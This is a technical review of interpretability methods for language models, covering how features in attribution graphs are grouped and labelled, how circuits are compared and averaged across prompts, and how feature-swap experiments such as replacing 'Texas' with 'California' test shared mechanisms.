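| Products | 132 | 23.5% | 0.5% | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| Paintings | 90 | 4.4% | 0.0% | 18.9% | 1.1% |

The labelled groups had an advantage in the "best" columns, because the researchers tried seven combinations of them but only three random sets. The random success rate for state capitals is also inconsistent. It falls from 4.6% to 0.7%, but taking the best of several attempts cannot lower a success rate. This does not affect the main result, because even if the three random sets had always succeeded on different pairs, a rate of 4.6% per set would give at most about 14% of pairs, far below 72.8%.

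The large gains over the standard intervention came mainly from steering fewer groups. Steering only the book and author groups succeeded on 66.7% of pairs, but adding the group for the character named in the prompt reduced this to 5.6%. For state capitals, steering the state and capital groups succeeded on 43.6%, and adding the city group reduced this to about 31%. Birardi and Paulo's explanation is that the character and city features encode the model's input, whereas the other groups encode what it should output.

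The standard strength of 20 was also often too high. In one swap towards Oklahoma, it made the model output a fragment of program code, while a strength of 5 produced the right answer.

Another comparison replaced the random features with the most influential features in the graph, matched to the labelled groups in total influence. These features succeeded on 4.2% of the pairs for state capitals and 4.4% for books. For paintings, they succeeded on 7.1% of the 56 pairs and the labelled groups on 16.1%, a difference too small to rule out chance. The abstract claims that the groups have the predicted effect in all four domains, but the evidence is much weaker for paintings than for the other three.

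Suppressing the original answer was a poor test of the labels. The standard random intervention removed it in 74% to 88% of cases, and in three domains did so more often than the labelled intervention. Birardi and Paulo explain that suppressing almost any large enough set of features disrupts the circuit. But the random intervention also amplified unrelated features by a factor of 20, which could have disrupted the output by itself. Either way, removing an answer with a strong intervention is weak evidence that a group has the right label, while producing a specific new answer is much stronger evidence.

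### Human and shuffled labels on the Dallas graph

The Dallas graph has a public set of 22 features grouped by hand, which allows a direct comparison with human work. Birardi and Paulo used different sets of features from the Dallas graph to try to make the model answer "Austin" to prompts about the 49 other states.

| Features amplified | States with at least one success |
|---|---|
| Probe-prompting groups | 40 of 49 |
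| Human groups | 38 of 49 |
| 100 most influential features | 6 of 49 |
| 21 most influential features | 3 of 49 |
| Human groups with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 |

The automatic groups matched the human ones in coverage, but they amplified an average of 96.5 features per attempt, compared with 4.0 for the human groups, and usually needed stronger amplification.

In the most telling test, the researchers kept the same 22 features and seven combinations of groups but shuffled the labels, so that a combination meant to contain the state and capital features contained others. No swap succeeded. The labels therefore carried information about which features to steer, and the real groups did not succeed just because there were several attempts.

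An earlier version of the experiment, in which the most influential features inherited the automatic labels, supports the same point. The researchers could use those labels to choose subsets of the top 21 features, and this succeeded for 63% of the states, compared with 6% when they amplified all 21 together. All of these experiments used automatically labelled features to suppress the original answer, so they compare only the labels on the Dallas side.

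### Limits of the probe-prompting results

Birardi and Paulo tested one model with one cross-layer transcoder (CLT), on English prompts that require two steps of factual recall. They don't claim that the method works for longer reasoning, code or dialogue. A French prompt produced incoherent groups until they added French function words.

They also set the thresholds by hand on a few pilot circuits. In their limitations, they say they did not measure the sensitivity to these choices, but they report a partial check in an appendix. Moving each of the four main thresholds by 10% changed the roles of 0.05% to 1.5% of features. This suggests the roles are stable, though it does not show how the changes would affect the swaps.

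The swap experiments include no other clustering method as a baseline, but the November 2025 version of the method was compared with two simple clusterings on a Michael Jordan graph with 172 features. Its groups were more consistent in the tokens that activated their members but less compact geometrically. That comparison did not include steering tests.

Some failures came from labels that correctly identified the features' topic but misdescribed their effect. To change the answer from a founder of Microsoft to Palmer Luckey, the founder of Oculus, the researchers amplified the features labelled as Oculus. These features instead promoted the name of the company's product, the Rift. The model gave "Rift" a probability of about 55% and "Palmer" almost none.

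### When meaning and causal role disagree

The two kinds of grouping can conflict even when every label is accurate. Suppose the Dallas graph contains two features, T1 and T2, that are both active in texts about Texas (the effects are invented):

| | T1 | T2 |
|---|---|---|
| Main source on this prompt | "Dallas" | "Dallas" |
| Strongest response to probes | "Texas" | "Texas" |
| Features it excites | State capitals | "Say Texas" |
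| Total effect on the "Austin" logit | +1.5 | −1.2 |

T2 lowers "Austin" indirectly, because the "say Texas" features inhibit "say Austin".

The description method would probably put both features in a "Texas" group. It has a rule for features that suppress a concept, but the rule applies only if the description mentions the suppression. The annotator sees the tokens that a feature directly promotes or suppresses, but T2 affects "Austin" through other features. T2 might promote "Texas" directly, but it would not necessarily get a "say" label. One real feature in the Dallas graph promoted the tokens "Texas", "TX" and "Texan", and the annotator still called it "Texas (state)". Probe prompting would also merge T1 and T2, because both respond most strongly to the same word.

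Grouping by causal role would separate them, because their contributions to the output conflict.

Removing T1 alone lowers the logit for "Austin" by 1.5, and removing T2 alone raises it by 1.2. If these effects add up, removing the merged "Texas" group lowers the logit by only 0.3.

*ADAG* reports two groups of neurons with similar labels but opposite effects. The prompt under study made Llama 3.1 8B Instruct give harmful medical advice in 28% of its responses. The researchers set one group of neurons at a time to zero and sampled 50 responses. Removing a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised the rate to 88%, as the label suggests. Removing a group labelled "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%. A method that grouped by meaning might well have combined the two groups under "safety" and hidden both effects.

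Grouping by meaning works better when the explanation depends on telling a city from its state. A researcher could combine the approaches by grouping features by meaning and then splitting any group whose members have opposing effects. For T1 and T2, this would give one "Texas" group that supports "Austin" and another that opposes it.

### What the metrics reward

Each method does well on measures close to its own definition of a group. Feature Detection, Text Detection and the consistency of peak tokens all measure readability, and a group made up of T1 and T2 would pass all three. That group would score badly on the share of pairs with opposing effects, which *ADAG* reports as a measure of causal coherence, but a group that mixed "Dallas" with "Texas" would not.

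Two other common measures, the completeness score and the related replacement score, depend on which features a diagram includes. The replacement score measures how much of the influence from the prompt to the answer passes through the selected features. Regrouping the same features barely changes either score, so neither assesses grouping. Birardi and Paulo's averages of 0.89 for completeness and 0.69 for replacement are therefore evidence about coverage, not about labels.

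A swap succeeds only if the label identifies the right features in two graphs and those features produce the intended answer. Swaps are therefore the most demanding of the tests, but they require a task with clear counterparts, such as two states that can be exchanged.

The published results cannot rank the three methods, because none of the papers reports a comparison with another of these methods on the same graphs:

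| Grouping by | Model | Units | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal role | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | MLP neurons | Variants of the same clustering, standard clustering methods |
| Descriptions | Gemma-2-2B | Per-layer transcoder features | Human groups, random baseline |
| Probe prompts | Gemma-2-2B-it | CLT features | Random features, influential features, human groups for Dallas |

The test of descriptions on Gemma's neurons comes closest to a comparison, but it used *ADAG*'s code only to trace the graphs and did not use its clustering. A proper comparison would apply all three methods to the same graphs and score each result for readability, opposing effects and success in swaps. The 15 hand-annotated graphs would be a good place to start.

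## When two prompts use the same mechanism

On 97 of 100 prompts about capitals, *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* found a group of features for the state or country that the prompt leaves unnamed. This suggests that Gemma-2-2B handles the Burlington prompt much as it handles the Dallas one. To decide whether it uses the same mechanism for both, a researcher has to define "the same" and then compare many graphs while keeping track of how they differ.

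### Four kinds of sameness

A claim that two prompts use the same mechanism can mean any of the following:

- The same features are active in both graphs.
- The same supernodes appear in both graphs, even if their members differ.
- The supernodes have the same connections.
- Suppressing or strengthening the corresponding supernodes has the same effect on both prompts.

One of these can be true while another is false. Suppose a quiz question and a travel guide both lead the model to name the capital of Texas (the feature numbers are invented):

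| Supernode | Features in the quiz question | Features in the travel guide |
|---|---|---|
| "Texas" | 101, 102 | 103 |
| "say a capital" | 201 | 202, 203 |
| "say Austin" | 301 | 302 |

The two graphs share no features but contain the same three supernodes. Feature splitting makes such cases likely, as with the narrow "during" features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard the generality they can detect from shared features as a lower bound.

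The labels also affect whether two graphs have the same supernodes. Lindsey and colleagues traced the Dallas prompt again with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The new graph had the same layout, with "California" where "Texas" had been and "say Sacramento" where "say Austin" had been. These supernodes match if they are labeled by role, such as "the state", but not if they are labeled by content. Describing a general mechanism for capitals requires labels by role, but loose enough labels would make almost any two-step question match any other.

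Two prompts can share features without sharing the connections between them. One feature can respond to several entangled concepts, which is partly why Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Circuit Insights*. It samples 100 activations of a single feature and clusters the texts by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to each activation. Two prompts in different clusters share the feature but activate it in different ways.

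Groups with matching roles can also differ in their effects. In the capitals experiments of *ADAG*, removing the group for Georgia sharply lowered the probability of "Atlanta", while removing the one for California left "Sacramento" clearly the most likely answer. The California group may be incomplete, or the model may have another route to "Sacramento". Different mechanisms can also respond alike, because suppressing part of each can make both fail. A matching response is therefore good evidence of a shared mechanism only if it is specific, such as a switch from the capital to the name of the state.

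### Comparing two graphs

A node is a feature at one token position, so a researcher comparing two prompts first has to decide which positions correspond. Prompts written from one template can be matched by role, with the city name in one prompt paired with the city name in the other. Even then, the positions may not match one-to-one, because "Fort Wayne" is two words and "Dallas" is one. Prompts with different wording often have no natural pairing.

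*Circuit-Diff* (2026), a method for locating factual knowledge in attribution graphs, avoids the problem by summing each feature's scores over all positions. This loses the difference between a feature's roles at "Dallas" and at "is". The loss may often be small, since Lindsey and colleagues typically found that a feature active on several nearby tokens had similar connections at each.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, also called Jaccard similarity:

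J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

In the Texas example, each graph has four features and they share none, so J = 0/8 = 0 for features. They share all three supernodes, so J = 3/3 = 1 for supernodes. If feature 201 replaced feature 202 in the travel guide's graph, the graphs would share one of seven distinct features, and J for features would rise only to 1/7 ≈ 0.14.

An overlap score means little without a baseline. If two circuits each contain a random 10% of a model's parts, their expected overlap is about 0.1 / (2 − 0.1) = 0.05. But a score far above chance can still be uninformative. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) extracted circuits of attention heads and whole MLP blocks for six tasks. Two methods of measuring importance gave circuits for addition that overlapped by only 0.23. With one of those methods, the circuits for addition and a science quiz overlapped by 0.56.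 Overlap can therefore depend more on the method used to find the circuits than on the task.

Jaccard similarity also counts every node equally. Two graphs that share their three most influential features and differ in 40 weak ones get a low score, even if those three account for most of the answer.

### Combining many graphs

With more than two prompts, a researcher can count how often each node appears. Li and Subramani did this for 1,000 prompts per task in five models. They defined each prompt's circuit as the 10% of nodes with the highest importance scores. For each task, they then took the nodes present in at least half of the circuits and measured how much of each prompt's circuit this common set covered. They also tested whether removing a task's own common set reduced accuracy more than removing another task's.

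| Unit | Median share covered by the common set | Extra accuracy lost with the task's own set |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

Large components recur on almost every prompt, but they also recur on other tasks, so we learn little about any one task from them. Neurons are specific to a task but vary from prompt to prompt. In Gemma-2-2B, sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent than neurons, so we should expect low overlap between feature graphs even within one task.

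The shared part can be important even when overlap is low. Removing the small common set of neurons usually did far more damage than removing the same number of random neurons. There were exceptions, including the task of completing a sentence with the right name, where removing the common neurons left accuracy unchanged.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* reports a similar pattern, with a common core and a varying periphery. It traced 100 prompts for each of several concepts, such as toxicity and sentiment. The features that best predicted the strength of the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. This ratio does not show how common they were, because if a random feature appeared in 1% of the graphs, a feature 21 times as common would still be missing from 79%.

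Averaging takes the size of a feature's contribution into account, but the kind of average matters. *Circuit-Diff* keeps a fact fixed, varies its phrasing over m prompts, and combines a feature's scores Φ(p) with a power mean:

((1/m) · Σₚ Φ(p)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A value of ρ = 1/2 favours features that recur across phrasings, and ρ = 2 favours features with a high score on any one phrasing. Here are two invented features on four phrasings:

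| Scores | Ordinary mean | ρ = 1/2 | ρ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |

The ordinary mean does not distinguish the two. *Circuit-Diff* also discards features that move in opposite directions on different phrasings. This removes noise, but it would also remove a feature that really plays opposite roles in two contexts.

Averaging an edge's strength across prompts requires deciding whether to count the prompts where the edge is missing. If an edge has a strength of 1.2 on two prompts out of ten and is absent from the rest, its average is 0.24 over all ten prompts and 1.2 over the two where it occurs. The first average describes the whole set, and the second describes the connection when the model uses it. A reader needs both averages, or one of them and the fraction of prompts where the edge occurs.

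### Two mechanisms in one average

An average can describe a circuit that the model never uses. Imagine 100 capitals prompts. On half of them, the model goes from the city to the state and then to the capital (path A). On the other half, it uses a memorised link from the city straight to the capital (path B). The numbers are invented contributions to the logit of the right answer:

| | Path A | Path B |
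|---|---|---|
| Prompts 1–50 | 4 | 0 |
| Prompts 51–100 | 0 | 4 |
| Average | 2 | 2 |

The averaged graph shows two parallel paths of equal strength, although no prompt used both. A model that used both paths on every prompt, each with a strength of 2, would give the same average. Averaging the effects of interventions would not distinguish the two cases either, because removing path A would lower the logit by 2 on average in both.

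Results for individual prompts distinguish the mixed case from the parallel case. Removing path A causes a drop of 4 on half of the prompts and no drop on the rest in the mixed case, but a drop of 2 on every prompt in the parallel case. So the single Dallas graph from Lindsey and colleagues, which contains both an intermediate step and a shortcut, is better evidence that the two coexist than an average over many cities would be.

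Computing one circuit for a whole dataset is the older practice. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues (2024), does this with sparse autoencoder features. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, by Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), describes the usual procedure, which is to score every edge on every example, average the scores, and keep the smallest set of top edges that preserves most of the model's behaviour. This procedure doesn't test whether the model uses the same mechanism on each example.

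Rai and colleagues tested the procedure on deliberate mixtures of two tasks. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which a model reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box. They measured how much of the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a circuit of 5% of the edges preserved, where 1 is all of it:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
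|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuits for the separate tasks fail on each other's examples, but the mixed circuit does well on both. The mixed circuit is mostly a union of the other two. Of its edges, 28% appear in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A circuit's high score on a varied dataset is therefore no evidence of a single mechanism.

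Even within one task, a circuit found on one set of prompts may also fail on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of tasks that differed in wording, complexity or subject, and checked whether the circuit for one variant worked on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, 43 had circuits that worked in both directions, 86 in only one direction, and 7 in neither. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that variant but 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

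Edge overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that worked in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that worked in one, and 0.45 for pairs that worked in neither. Even that last figure is far above the roughly 0.03 expected for random circuits of this size.

These circuits consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, so the figures do not apply to graphs of features. Feature graphs still have the same problem, because averaging discards the same information whatever the units are.

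### Sorting the prompts first

Rai and colleagues propose grouping the examples before averaging. Their method lists the edges that account for 99% of the importance on each example, compresses each list to 20 numbers, and groups the examples with k-means. It separated the tasks in all three of their task mixtures. It also largely separated the variants in all seven cases where neither circuit worked on the other variant, although the researchers set the number of groups in advance. In four of those seven cases, the resulting circuits clearly covered different variants. Random groups showed a boundary between variants in two.

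For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping. It can detect a sharp division between mechanisms, but it is unreliable when mechanisms partly overlap.

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and clustered the circuits by Jaccard distance. They used the task of choosing the right name, with two orders of names:

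- "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to" requires the name that came first.
- "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to" requires the name that came second.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they formed a larger number of small clusters that matched differences in wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". A set of prompts that all use the same mechanism in one model may therefore use several in another.

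Franco and colleagues summarise each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. Unlike an average, this is always a circuit that the model used on some prompt. In GPT-2 Small, one late attention head appeared in both representative circuits but received very different information in each. When the answer was the second name, the head relied on a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the answer was the first name, it relied on more general cues about sentence structure. Counting shared components would not have revealed this difference. The descriptions of the signals come from a language model, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

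### Subtracting what all prompts share

Features that appear on every prompt in a family are often background, such as those that detect a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues suggested omitting them from diagrams. On addition prompts, this makes the graph easier to read and keeps the features that determine which number the model gives.

However, the answer may depend on the background. Without the features that indicate a number is needed, the remaining ones might not produce a number. Li and Subramani's experiments also suggest this. They divided pairs of circuits into components shared by both tasks and components specific to one. Removing the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. For addition, removing the task-specific components reduced accuracy by 95%, compared with 25% on the other tasks.

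Subtracting the common features can also remove part of the mechanism. If every capitals prompt activates "say a capital", subtraction deletes that step. The remaining diagram contains "Texas" and "say Austin" but doesn't show why the model names a city instead of the state.

A safer comparison uses a second family of prompts that don't require the step being studied, such as prompts that ask only which state contains Dallas. Features that appear in both families are more likely to be background, while "say a capital" should appear only in the first. A researcher can group the background features in their own supernode instead of deleting them, so the diagram still shows what the answer depends on.

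### Harmful medical advice across 150 prompts

*ADAG* used variation between prompts to look for the causes of a failure. Its medical-advice prompt came from Chowdhury and colleagues, who had also measured how often Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to more than 150 reworded versions. The rate ranged from 0% to 88.5% across these versions.

*ADAG* traced a circuit for every version, starting from the last token before the model's reply, and sorted the neurons from all versions into 20 groups. For each group, it calculated the correlation across versions between the group's attribution and the rate of harmful answers. It then removed each group or doubled its activations on the original prompt and sampled 50 replies. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each reply was harmful. With no intervention, 28% of replies were harmful.

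| Group | Correlation | Harmful when removed | Harmful when doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "pills safety redirect" | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| "ridiculous-to-introductory" | +0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| "urgent medication reminders" | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| "medication safety deflection" | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| "unsafe pill advice framing" | +0.24 | 56% | 38% |

For the first two groups, the correlation and the interventions agree. "Pills safety redirect" contributed more on versions with fewer harmful answers, and removing it made harmful answers much more common. "Ridiculous-to-introductory", which responds to the word "ridiculous", had the opposite pattern.

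For the other three groups, the correlation and the removal results disagree. Removing "urgent medication reminders" eliminated harmful answers, even though this group also contributed more on the safer versions. The replies remained coherent, so the model had not simply broken down. *ADAG* suggests that this group supports following instructions in general. A version that is safer for another reason might activate the group more strongly without the group making it safer. A researcher who relied only on the correlation would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this group and about "medication safety deflection".

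With 50 replies, each percentage in the table has a standard error of about 6 points. The results of 88%, 90% and 0% are clearly different from 28%, but the smaller differences, at 20% and 38%, may be noise.

The study is good evidence that two groups affect the answer on the original prompt and that their contributions vary with harm across the versions. It is weaker evidence that they have the same effect on every version, because the researchers intervened on only one. Repeating the removal on, say, 20 versions chosen at random would test this directly and show whether "pills safety redirect" has any effect on versions where its attribution is already low.

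### Planning in models of different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen looked for a mechanism across prompts by defining the role its features must play. They say that a model engages in latent planning if it has an internal representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to produce that word more than one token later.
2. Backward planning: it also causes the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it.

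The second condition excludes many cases in which a model merely represents a later word. In the prompt "The capital of Texas", an "Austin" feature might already be active and later lead to "Austin". But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was, so the feature probably doesn't cause that word.

The main test used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where a model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". It covered five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five produced "a" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, but the two smallest never produced "an". Success with "an" rose with model size and exceeded 80% only in the 14B model.

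Hanna and Ameisen first examined some of the graphs by hand, then wrote a rule to find planning features in all of them. A feature had to be active on the last token, and either promote the planned word or have that word appear in at least five of the ten texts that activate the feature most. An "accountant" feature on one prompt and an "astronaut" feature on another can both satisfy the rule, so the method can match features that play the same role on different prompts even when the features themselves differ.

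Setting a model's planning features to zero made the right article less likely on prompts the model had answered correctly. Multiplying those features by five made the right article much more likely on prompts it had failed, while multiplying random features did not help. These effects were almost entirely limited to prompts that required "an". On prompts that required "a", the models could rely on the more common article. An average over all the prompts would therefore have understated the role of planning on the "an" prompts and overstated it on the "a" prompts.

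The experiment also shows a risk of subtracting common features. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planning features but held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker. Part of the effect passes through features that promote "a" or "an". Such features are useful on every prompt in the family, so subtraction could remove them and leave "accountant" with little connection to "an".

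The 4B and 8B models had some of the same mechanism. They had far fewer planning features active on prompts where they failed to produce "an" than on prompts where they succeeded. The 14B model had many active in both cases.

The researchers generated 985 opening lines for rhyming couplets and had each model write the second line. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time. For each couplet, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence that they plan ahead.

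To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the second lines written with and without this intervention. They then had the model complete both lines while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the model had planned backward, the line written for the new rhyme should have made that rhyme easier to produce. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often from both lines.

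Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models do not use one circuit for all planning tasks. The successful circuits often share a pattern where features for the planned word activate features for the words before it. The pattern is general in that the circuits share roles and connections, but a model may have it when choosing a grammatical article and lack it when writing poems.

### How the prompts were chosen

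All of these results depend on which prompts the researchers used. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published case studies from the successes. They call the cases "existence proofs" and say that the limits of their tools undoubtedly bias the sample. They chose their labels and supernodes before measuring the effects of interventions, which kept them from adjusting the groups to fit the results but did not make the prompts representative.

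Looking only at readable graphs could introduce a large bias. If 25 of the 100 prompts in a family had readable graphs and all 25 showed an intermediate step, the step might occur on all 100 prompts or on only those 25. The readable graphs probably overstate how often the model uses clear steps, because a mechanism with a few clear steps is easier to read than a diffuse one.

If a mechanism is missing from a graph, the model may still have used it. Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned word in about half of the poems they investigated. The model may not always plan, or the CLT may lack features for some of the words. The share of graphs that contain a mechanism can therefore differ from the share of prompts on which the model uses it.

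Filtering by the model's success also limits the conclusion. Hanna and Ameisen traced only couplets in which the model had rhymed. That is reasonable for explaining how it rhymes, but the resulting circuit does not describe what the model does with opening lines in general.

### What sample would support a general claim

To claim that "the model generally does this", a researcher needs to define the set of prompts the claim covers, such as English questions about the capitals of American states. The researcher should draw prompts from that set before seeing any graphs and report the result for every prompt drawn, including those with unreadable graphs or wrong answers.

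The number of prompts limits how strong the claim can be. If a mechanism appears on 10 out of 10 random prompts, the true rate could still be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. The mechanism would have to appear on 59 out of 59 prompts to raise that lower bound to 95%. If it appears on 97 out of 100, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 91% to 99%.

These calculations assume independent prompts. Fifty questions that differ only in the name of the city sample 50 cities but only one wording. The circuits in Pythia-160M varied with small changes in phrasing, so a general claim about capitals questions needs to be tested on many wordings as well as many cities. It also needs to be tested on cases where a different mechanism is likely, such as famous cities for which the model may have memorised the answer.

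The researcher should define the supernodes on one part of the sample and test them on the rest. On each test prompt, the same intervention on the supernodes should have the predicted effect, while intervening on random groups of features of the same size should not. The researcher should report the distribution of effects across prompts, because a moderate average may come from a mechanism the model uses weakly on every prompt or strongly on half of them.

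## Moving features from one prompt to another

Comparing graphs can show that two prompts have matching supernodes, but not that one would work in place of the other. To test this, researchers take a supernode found on one prompt, put its activations into another prompt in place of the matching supernode's, and check whether the model gives the answer they predicted.

### The transfer test

The prompt that supplies the features is the donor, and the prompt that receives them is the recipient. With the Oakland prompt as the donor and the Dallas prompt as the recipient, the test has four steps:

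1. The researcher traces both prompts, groups the features and predicts an answer. If "California" and "Texas" have the same role, the Dallas prompt with "California" in place of "Texas" should produce "Sacramento".
2. The researcher records the activation aᵢ of each "California" feature on the donor prompt.
3. On the recipient prompt, the researcher multiplies the "Texas" features by a factor M of zero or less and sets each "California" feature to k · aᵢ.
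4. The researcher runs the rest of the model and compares its answer with the prediction.

If the "California" features are normally inactive on the recipient prompt, the MLP output at a given layer changes by

Δ = Σᵢ k · aᵢ · dᵢ + Σⱼ (M − 1) · aⱼ · dⱼ

Here i runs over the "California" features, j runs over the "Texas" features, and d is a feature's decoder vector for that layer. With k = 1, the moved features have the same activations as on the donor prompt. With k = 6, a feature with an activation of 2 on the donor prompt has an activation of 12 on the recipient.

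A successful transfer is stronger evidence of a shared role than overlap between graphs, because a feature can appear in two graphs and do different things in each. It shows that the rest of the recipient prompt's circuit responds to the new group of features much as it did to the old one. The prediction is also specific, because few of the many interventions that stop the model from answering "Austin" make it answer "Sacramento".

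The test is most informative when neither prompt normally produces the predicted answer. "Sacramento" is already the answer to the donor prompt, so the swap would also work if the "California" features represented that answer as well as the state. A better test would put the same features into a question about the largest city in the state containing Dallas, where the predicted answer is "Los Angeles".

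Even a successful swap is evidence only about the later part of the mechanism. The researcher activates the "California" features directly, so the test doesn't show whether the model gets from Oakland to California the way it gets from Dallas to Texas. As in any steering experiment, the result also depends on the chosen strength and layers. Features may also be unusually easy to swap between prompts with clear graphs.

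### Replacing "Texas"

Lindsey and colleagues carried out this swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They inhibited the "Texas" group and activated the "California" features from the Oakland prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues also replaced the "Texas" features with groups that did not represent a U.S. state. These swaps required larger injections to change the answer. They suggest that such features may fit less naturally into the circuit active on the Dallas prompt. This is plausible because the prompt includes the word "state", whose features stay active during the swap.

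The grouping could also explain the difference. If the group for a country captured less of the model's representation than the group for California, a researcher would have to amplify the country group more to make an equally large change. Comparing the lengths of the added vectors instead of the multipliers would help separate the two explanations.

Birardi and Paulo swapped features between every pair of states in Gemma-2-2B-it, so the pairs were not hand-picked, and most swaps succeeded with the best settings. The swaps could redirect the answer through the features for the city, the state or the capital, or through a combination. A swap that includes the capital's features is weak evidence for an intermediate step, because those features may directly make the capital a more likely answer.

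### Moving a planned word between poems

Lindsey and colleagues also moved features between poems. Claude 3.5 Haiku continued the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

The researchers took a feature for "green" that played the same planning role in a different poem. They activated it in the carrot poem while suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features, testing one token position at a time. The intervention affected the final word only when applied at the line break, where the original planning features were active. This is evidence against the explanation that a strong "green" feature makes the model say "green" wherever it is added.

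They then injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of the lines they show as a success ends in "hare" instead of "rabbit", so either they counted leniently or the example is misplaced.

The random sample makes this better evidence of generality than a few chosen pairs would be, though it covers only two words. A transfer may still reveal little about earlier steps. After a first line ending in "light", the injected feature produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. The model wrote towards "green", but the injection had bypassed the process that normally chooses a rhyming word.

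### An antonym prompt in three languages

The most detailed transfer experiments by Lindsey and colleagues used a request for the opposite of "small", written in English, French and Chinese. The French version was "Le contraire de "petit" est", followed by an opening quotation mark. Claude 3.5 Haiku completed each version in the language of the prompt.

The three graphs had similar layouts. Features for the concept of smallness and features for antonyms led to "say large" features, and a separate set of features tracked the language. The supernodes the researchers considered multilingual contained 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in all three pruned graphs. Comparing only the pruned graphs would therefore have understated how many features the prompts shared, because a feature can be active on a prompt without having enough influence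 to survive pruning.

To test the layout, the researchers changed one part of the request at a time:

| Part changed | Features moved | Where | Resulting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | "Synonym" features from an English prompt, in place of "antonym" features | Last token, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | Heat features from an English prompt about "hot", in place of size features | The word for "small", early layers | An antonym of "hot" in the prompt's language |
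| Language | Features that detect another language, in place of the original ones | Last token, first few layers | The antonym of "small" in the other language |

These results are more convincing than the swap of California for Texas. Synonym features from an English prompt produced a French synonym on the French prompt, which neither prompt would normally have produced. The same features led to a different word in each language, so they cannot just have carried one answer. They must have specified the operation, while the recipient prompt supplied the input word and the language.

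The main weakness is the strength of the intervention. The researchers set the synonym features to six times their activation on the donor prompt, which they call unnatural. The answer changed at about four times the donor activation, and this threshold was fairly consistent across the languages. The consistency suggests that the operation has a similar weight in all three circuits, but even fourfold activation is far from the model's normal operation.

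The "say large" features weakened during this swap, as the diagram predicts. Earlier features did not change, but this is not evidence for the diagram, because a change in the middle layers cannot affect the layers before them.

The synonym features are also not the antonym features with the opposite sign. Their encoder vectors all have positive inner products with those of the antonym features, so the two groups respond to partly similar inputs, and their decoder vectors are at most slightly opposed. Suppressing "antonym" is therefore not equivalent to adding "synonym", and the result depends on both the suppression and the moved features.

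### Shared and language-specific parts

This circuit uses the same operation and operand features across languages, and its language-specific features are at the two ends. Early features detect the language from cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text, and late features turn the concept of largeness into a word in that language.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the representation is multilingual, with English as the default output. The multilingual "say large" features often have stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their translations, which depend more on language-specific output features. The English quotation-mark features act mostly by suppressing other features that would suppress "large" in English and promote it in other languages.

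The link from the antonym features to "say large" is less certain than the others in the diagram. The antonym features seem to act on "say large" by changing which positions attention heads attend to. Attribution graphs don't show this effect, so the researchers inferred the link and drew it as a dotted line.

### Features common to translated texts

To test whether sharing extends beyond a few prompts, Lindsey and colleagues collected paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations by Claude. For each paragraph, they recorded every feature active anywhere in the text. They calculated the intersection over union of these features for each pair of languages at each layer. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages to measure how much overlap comes from features that are active on almost any text.

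Feature overlap between languages was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle, as in the antonym circuit. Claude 3.5 Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, and the difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the pairs that do not share an alphabet. English and French have many letters and word fragments in common, so some of their overlap could come from spelling. This is much less likely for the pairs that include Chinese, so their overlap is better evidence of shared meaning.

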